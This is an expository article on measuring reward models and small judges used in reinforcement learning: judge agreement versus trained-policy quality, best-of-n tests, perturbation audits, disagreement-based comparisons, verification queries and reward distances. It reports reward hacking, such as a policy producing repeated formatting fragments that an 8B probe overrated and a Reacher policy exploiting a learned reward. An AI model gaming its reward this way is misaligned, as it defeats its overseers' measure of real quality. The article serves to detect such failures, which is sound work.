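In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained policies to answer science questions, using a judge's scores over many steps. The judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was a weighted share of the criteria that the answer met. Most of the judges were probes, small classifiers that read the internal state of a language model. One judge was generative and wrote out its verdicts.

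The researchers first measured how well each judge agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts on a fixed set of answers. They used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria and equals 1 for perfect agreement. They then trained the same starting model with each judge and had GPT-4o score the final policies on 100 new questions. Before training, the model scored 0.232.

| Judge | Agreement on fixed answers | Score of the trained policy | 95% interval |
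|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490 to 0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573 to 0.708 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514 to 0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432 to 0.575 |
| 8B generative judge | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523 to 0.662 |

The 8B probe had the highest agreement with GPT-4o but trained the worst policy. The generative judge had by far the lowest agreement but trained the second-best policy.

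Xie and colleagues suggest that the 8B probe's rewards had stopped distinguishing between answers. Their training algorithm, GRPO, compares several answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones, so it learns little if all the rewards are equal. In eight groups of four answers from late in training, the 8B probe gave every answer a reward above 0.95, and the standard deviation within groups averaged only 0.0005, compared with 0.032 for the 1.7B probe and 0.102 for the generative judge.

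This evidence comes from the end of training, so it can't show which came first. The 8B probe may have given uniformly high rewards from the start, so the policy learned little. Or the policy may have learned to produce answers that the probe overrated. One of the policy's answers was full of repeated formatting fragments, and GPT-4o gave it a score of zero, which suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. Measuring agreement on a fixed set of answers would miss both problems.

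The experiment is weaker evidence about judge size. The researchers trained only one policy with each judge, using one seed. The 13.7-point gap between the 1.7B and 8B probes is unlikely to be due to the choice of 100 questions (p ≈ 0.006 even in an unpaired test), but the 5.5-point gap between the 1.7B and 4B probes could easily be. The researchers also fitted the judges used in training separately, on a smaller set of labelled answers than the judges in the agreement test. That test measured agreement with GPT-4o on single criteria, which is different from pairwise accuracy.

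The table also does not show that more accurate judges train worse policies in general. Agreement and policy score have a rank correlation of −0.4 among the four probes, but four probes are too few to establish a trend in either direction. Their agreement scores also span only seven points. Accuracy may well separate good judges from very poor ones but fail to rank several good ones.

Researchers would need to repeat the reinforcement learning to claim that a 1.7B probe is a better training judge than a larger one. If policies trained with the same judge varied by three points between seeds, three runs per judge would detect a gap of about nine points with 80% power, even with unlimited test questions, which would be enough to confirm a difference as large as the one between the 1.7B and 8B probes. Detecting a 5.5-point gap would take about six runs per judge.

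## Choosing comparisons that expose a failure sooner

If a failure affects twice the share of comparisons, an accuracy test needs only about a quarter as many to detect it. Researchers can often raise that share a great deal by choosing which comparisons to test, but accuracy on those comparisons no longer estimates accuracy on ordinary ones.

### Testing on optimised outputs

The most direct method uses the reward model's own scores to pick the outputs. With best-of-n sampling, it works as follows:

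1. Generate n outputs for each prompt with the starting policy.
2. Keep the output that the reward model scores highest.
3. Pair it with a reference output for the same prompt.
4. Score both under the true reward and count how often the chosen output wins.

The reward model from the last section gives its highest scores to the 0.1% of answers that have a defect. It takes about 1,500 random comparisons to have a 95% chance of seeing a mistake, but only three best-of-1,000 choices, because the top-scored answer out of 1,000 is defective 63% of the time. Both tests require 3,000 answers, but the second needs only three labels instead of 1,500 because it uses the reward model's scores to find the defective answers. This reduction matters mainly when people, rather than a formula, supply the labels.

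The advantage mostly disappears when a failure affects all outputs equally. Suppose each reward model in the length example picks the answer it scores highest out of 16. The healthy model's choices average 1.59 standard deviations above an ordinary answer in true reward, and the faulty model's average 1.41. Telling the two models apart this way takes about 95 prompts and 1,500 answers, whereas the accuracy test needs 225 comparisons and 450 answers.

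The reference output determines what the test can show. The best of the 16 answers under the true reward is too strict a reference, since even the healthy model achieves only 90% of the gain from choosing that answer. A random answer from the starting policy is a lenient reference, and losing to it would show that optimisation does harm. To detect a smaller shortfall, the researcher needs to know how well a healthy reward model would do.

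Best-of-n can only select outputs that the starting policy already produces, but reinforcement learning can find others, such as the spinning arm in Tien and colleagues' Reacher task. There the learned reward scored the bad policy far above the good one, so the reward model would probably misrank nearly every pair with one trajectory from each. If it were as accurate on these pairs as on held-out comparisons (96.6%), it would misrank two in a row about once in 900 tries. Two comparisons would therefore be enough to expose the failure, after two training runs of a million steps each.

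Those two comparisons are evidence about only one trained policy, and a policy trained from another seed might exploit a different weakness in the reward model, or none. Saving the policy at several stages of training also helps, because a reward model can pass after light optimisation and fail after more.

### Perturbed copies

A cheaper approach is to alter comparisons in ways that shouldn't change the preferred output. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, test whether such changes lower a reward model's confidence in the right answer. For each comparison i, they compute the predicted probability that the preferred output wins, before and after the change:

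$$D_i = \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big) - \sigma\big(r'(\text{preferred}) - r'(\text{rejected})\big)$$

Here r′ is the score of the altered text. If the change has no systematic effect, an eight-point fall in confidence should be as likely as an eight-point rise. The paired permutation test therefore flips the sign of each D at random, recomputes the t statistic (the average of D divided by its standard error), and repeats this many times. The p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1), where B is the number of repetitions and c is the number of them that gave a t statistic at least as large as the original. With 999 repetitions and 11 such results, p is 0.012.

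The effect size is Cohen's d, the average of D divided by its standard deviation. If confidence falls by four points on average with a standard deviation of 20, d is 0.2. A one-sided 5% test has 80% power with about 6.2/d² comparisons, which is 155 for d = 0.2 and 25 for d = 0.5. The altered copies need no new labels, provided the right answer stays the same.

Zang and colleagues used ten kinds of change. Five affect the prompt: emphasis marks, extra spaces around punctuation, a random username, a random web link and typing errors. Five affect the responses: synonyms, a longer version, Markdown formatting, translation, and translation combined with formatting. Because they ran ten tests on each reward model, they controlled the false discovery rate with a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure that sets a more lenient limit for tests likely to have a real effect.

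The audit covered 26 reward models. On chat comparisons, the paper's table shows that 22 models had at least one significant drop in confidence, and 15 (21 according to the paper's text) had a significant drop in both groups of changes. Translation lowered confidence significantly in 22 models and synonyms in 20, while extra spaces around punctuation affected only three. Confidence fell much less on maths and code than on chat and safety.

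The translation and synonym results are hard to interpret because the paper describes these changes in one place as preserving the meaning of the responses and in another as altering its core. If a translation blurs the difference between two answers, a drop in confidence may be correct. The significance markers also need care. The table marks an effect of 0.109 for one model as significant but not an effect of 0.186 for another, even though both come from the same chat subset and the larger effect should have the smaller p-value. The markers probably reflect the adjusted significance limits, which differ from test to test.

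A reward model fails the audit for a given change if the drop is significant and d exceeds a margin chosen by the user. Failing doesn't show that the true effect exceeds the margin, since d would exceed the margin about half the time even if the true effect only equaled it. Showing that would require the lower end of the confidence interval for d to be above the margin. The result also depends on the scale of the scores. An overconfident model whose probabilities are nearly all 99% or more can look robust because changes in its score gaps hardly affect those probabilities.

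To test whether the audit predicts training results, Zang and colleagues chose five reward models with low risk and five with high risk. They trained two policies with each model, one on ordinary data and one on altered prompts and responses, and had GPT-5 compare the two. The rank correlation between risk and the win rate of the policy trained on altered data was −0.881, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.97 to −0.56 for ten models. Choosing models from the two extremes tends to make a correlation stronger than it would be across all 26. The win rate also measures only how much the altered data hurt, so a reward model that produced two equally bad policies would score about 50%.

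### Comparisons on which reward models disagree

Comparing two reward models with McNemar's test requires labels only where the models pick different outputs. In the length example, that is about eight of the 128 shared comparisons.

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, go further and label only the largest disagreements. They drew 1,000 prompts from a pool based on six benchmarks, which they had rewritten to be harder, and collected five answers to each from a group of 20 language models. After rescaling every reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1, they computed the discrepancy between models A and B on each pair of answers:

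$$\Big|\big[s_A(a_1)-s_A(a_2)\big]-\big[s_B(a_1)-s_B(a_2)\big]\Big|$$

For each pair of reward models, only the ten comparisons with the largest discrepancy were kept. Ten reward models make 45 pairs, so Claude Sonnet 4 judged 450 comparisons instead of all 10,000 possible ones. A Bradley-Terry model then turned the wins into a ranking.

The top reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, agreed with the judge on 91.6% of its comparisons. The bottom one, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, agreed on 24.9%, although it comes from the same family as the leading model on *RewardBench 2*. These rates show how each model did against the other nine on the comparisons where they disagreed most, so 24.9% doesn't mean the model is worse than guessing. If the two models in a pair always disagree, exactly one matches the judge each time, so the average agreement across all models has to be 50%. The ten published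 rates average 49.9%.

To estimate ordinary accuracy from selected comparisons, the researcher has to give every comparison a known chance of selection and weight the results accordingly:

$$\text{estimated accuracy} = \frac1N\sum_{\text{labelled}}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

N is the number of comparisons in the pool, y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and π is the chance that the researcher would select a given comparison. Suppose two models, A and B, disagree on 1,500 of 10,000 comparisons. The researcher labels a random 150 of these disagreements, and A is right on 100 and B on 50. The researcher also labels a random 100 of the 8,500 agreements, and both models are right on 76. Each labelled disagreement represents ten comparisons, and each labelled agreement represents 85.

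| | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 250 labelled comparisons | 70.4% | 50.4% | 20 points |
| Weighted estimate for the pool | 74.6% | 69.6% | 5 points |

The weighted gap has a standard error of about 1.2 points, compared with 2.4 for 250 comparisons drawn at random. Random selection would need about four times as many labels to reach the same precision. Luo and colleagues' rule can't be corrected by weighting, because it always selects the comparisons with the ten largest discrepancies and all the others have no chance of selection.

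The rescaling may also favour some models. If a reward model gives one output an extreme score, rescaling pushes its remaining scores close together, and the discrepancy depends mostly on the gaps between the other model's scores. The rule then tends to select comparisons on which the other model is most confident, where that model is more likely to be right.

Rankings were stable over five runs with new prompts and answers, and most models stayed in the same or a neighbouring place. Rankings from the same number of randomly selected comparisons varied much more. The method is therefore precise, but a selection rule that favoured certain models would also give stable rankings. The labels look sound. On 200 selected comparisons, three language-model judges agreed with the majority vote of three researchers 92.5% to 94.5% of the time. Such high agreement suggests that one of the two reward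 models often made an obvious mistake.

Disagreements between reward models can't reveal a failure that all the models share. If every model overvalues length to the same degree, they will all give the same wrong answer, and a researcher would need an optimised output or a perturbed copy to see the problem.

### Questions designed to test a known reward

A researcher who knows the true reward as a formula can work out which comparisons separate acceptable learned rewards from unacceptable ones. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) likens this to a driving test, in which a few well-chosen questions should be enough to assess any candidate.

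Consider a delivery robot whose true reward is +1 for each delivery and −2 for each breakage. Its learned reward uses the same two features with unknown weights w₁ and w₂. The first question offers two deliveries without a breakage, or three deliveries with one breakage. The first option is better under the true reward, and a learned reward that agrees must satisfy

$$2w_1 > 3w_1 + w_2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w_1 + w_2 < 0$$

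On a graph with w₁ and w₂ as its axes, this condition is a half-plane, the region on one side of a line through the origin. The second question offers a choice between three deliveries with one breakage and nothing. The right answer is now to deliver, so 3w₁ + w₂ > 0. The two half-planes overlap in a wedge where the penalty for a breakage is larger than the reward for one delivery but smaller than the reward for three. With more features, each question defines a half-space, and the acceptable weights lie where all the half-spaces overlap.

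Suppose the robot only faces two decisions. Rushing gains one delivery and causes one breakage, and a shortcut gains three deliveries and causes one breakage. Any learned reward in the wedge leads the robot to avoid rushing and take the shortcut, so two questions are enough to verify its behaviour without measuring the weights exactly. They might not be enough for other decisions. If a new shortcut gained five deliveries and caused two breakages, the robot should take it, but a robot that valued a breakage at −2.8 would refuse.

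A learned reward with a breakage weight of −0.9 fails the first question. If random comparisons involved every combination of differences in the two features equally often, this reward would misrank about 12% of them, by the same argument about angles as in the length example. It would then take 24 random comparisons to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake.

Brown and colleagues prove that such tests can verify exact alignment if the true and learned rewards are linear combinations of the same known features and the agent is rational, meaning it always chooses the best action under its own reward. In a small grid world with a goal, ordinary ground and water, two preference questions were enough to verify any rational robot. In a driving simulation, the tester first had to infer a simulated person's reward from up to 100 preferences. The best tests then classified every learned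 reward correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. A pilot with real human preferences reached 72% accuracy.

Large reward models fit these assumptions poorly. Many compute their score as a linear combination of internal features, but the true reward may not use the same features. A trained policy is also seldom perfectly rational, so a reward model could pass the test and the policy could still behave badly.

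The paper describes a test that needs only two queries, however many states there are. It doesn't require linear rewards, but the agent must be rational, and the tester must be able to build two artificial environments and observe the agent's entire policy in each. The tester first rescales the true reward so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. In every other state, the agent can stay where it is or take a gamble that leads to the best state with some probability and to the worst state otherwise. For a state worth 0.6, the first environment might offer a 55% chance of the best state and the second a 65% chance. An agent that stays put in the first environment and gambles in the second must value the state at between 0.55 and 0.65.

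A "query" in this result is a whole policy. With 1,000 states, the two queries reveal 1,996 separate choices, so the result does not mean that two comparisons can certify a reward model.

Checking a reward still takes far fewer comparisons than learning one. In *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026) prove lower bounds on the number of comparisons needed to learn a reward from error-free preferences when the reward can differ at each step. With 100 combinations of state and action and ten steps, the worst case takes at least 49,500 comparisons if the researcher chooses them all in advance. If each choice can depend on earlier answers, the bound is on the order of 6,600. Much of this effort goes into ranking the 100 combinations at each step. A tester who already knows the ranking can check it by comparing neighbours, which takes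 99 comparisons per step, or 990 in all.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

When the true reward function is known, the researcher can also compare the learned one with it directly. Simply subtracting one from the other would count harmless differences, such as a change of scale or potential shaping. Potential shaping adds reward when the agent moves closer to a goal and subtracts reward when it moves away, in amounts that leave the best behaviour unchanged.

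EPIC, which Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes potential shaping from both rewards and then computes their correlation ρ over a chosen set of situations. The distance is

$$\text{EPIC distance} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. In the length example, the healthy model's correlation of 0.9 gives a distance of 0.22, and the faulty model's correlation of 0.8 gives 0.32. Telling these correlations apart takes about 48 comparisons, instead of the 225 needed for the accuracy test, because the correlation uses the size of each difference in true reward as well as its sign.

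The result depends on which situations the researcher includes, as Tien and colleagues' two networks showed. Later distances address parts of this problem. The Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (2022) focuses on transitions that can occur in the environment, and STARC (2023) is a family of distances that bound how much worse a policy could become by optimising the learned reward.

Brown and colleagues rescale both rewards to run from 0 to 1, then take the largest difference between them in any state. If that difference is at most ε(1 − γ)/2, a rational agent loses at most ε in total reward, where γ is the discount applied to each later step. With γ at 0.9 and a largest difference of 0.05, the loss is at most 1, out of a possible total of 10. Because the measure is a maximum, a single badly misjudged state can't be averaged away, but the researcher has to check every state, which is feasible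 in a grid world and impossible for all the answers a chatbot could give.

### When choosing prompts does not help

A researcher who doesn't know in advance where two systems differ might collect a few labels on each kind of prompt, then focus on the kinds that look most informative. Lee studied this two-stage approach for votes comparing pairs of language models and found that it helps only if the difference is concentrated in a few kinds of prompt.

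The evidence in a vote grows with the square of the margin, which is the distance of the win rate from 50%. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of prompt, and a model has either a 30-point margin on two kinds and no advantage on the others, or a six-point margin on all ten. The average margin is six points in both cases, so a proportional sample needs about 545 votes for 80% power. Lee's suggested settings use about 23 screening votes on each kind, or 230 in total.

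| Where the difference lies | Votes, proportional sample | Votes, two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of prompt | 545 | about 250, if the screening finds the right two |
| Spread evenly over all ten | 545 | about 775 |

When the difference is spread evenly, no kind of prompt is more informative than another, and the screening votes are wasted. Lee also proves that, in the worst case, no allocation chosen without prior knowledge can beat proportional sampling by more than a constant factor, because the whole difference could lie in a kind of prompt that the researcher samples less than its share. The theorem doesn't include a value for the constant, which matters because a factor of two would affect most budgets.

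Lee tested the approach by resampling existing human votes. In Chatbot Arena, almost every prompt appears only once for a given pair of models, so Lee grouped the prompts into broad types, for example by language. Two-stage sampling brought no improvement on average in this data. On MT-Bench, a fixed set of prompts with several votes on each, it raised average power over 15 pairs of models from 6.7% to 8.1%. Both figures are barely above 5%, the rate at which the test would report a difference if there were none.

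Lee concludes that curated prompts such as MT-Bench's make differences easier to detect. Consistent with this, the variance in win rates between prompts was typically about 1.5 times as large in Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench for pairs of models in both datasets. But the claim that curated prompts produce larger margins doesn't fit Lee's table. The median margin was 28.5 points on MT-Bench and 32.1 in Chatbot Arena, and the margin was ten points or less for 3 of 15 pairs on MT-Bench and 6 of 34 in Chatbot Arena.

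All these figures describe people judging the outputs of language models, so they don't show how large or how concentrated the differences between reward models are. The limit on allocation also applies less strictly to reward models, because a researcher can score every output before buying any labels. If two reward models disagree on 2% of maths comparisons and 30% of safety comparisons, any difference in their accuracy probably lies mostly in safety.
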